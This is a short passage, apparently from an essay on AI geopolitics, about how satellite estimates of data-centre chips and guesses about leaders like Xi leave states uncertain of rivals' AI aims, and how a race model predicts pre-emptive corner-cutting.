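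Outsiders face much the same uncertainty with AI. Satellite images helped Cottier and Bye estimate how many chips a data centre holds, but the images do not show whether its owners are training a model for medicine or for weapons. If governments rely instead on what they know about a rival's leader, they could easily misjudge Xi by treating him as a revolutionary because of his father or his party. In the race model, a state that wrongly believes its rival will cut corners has a reason to do so first.
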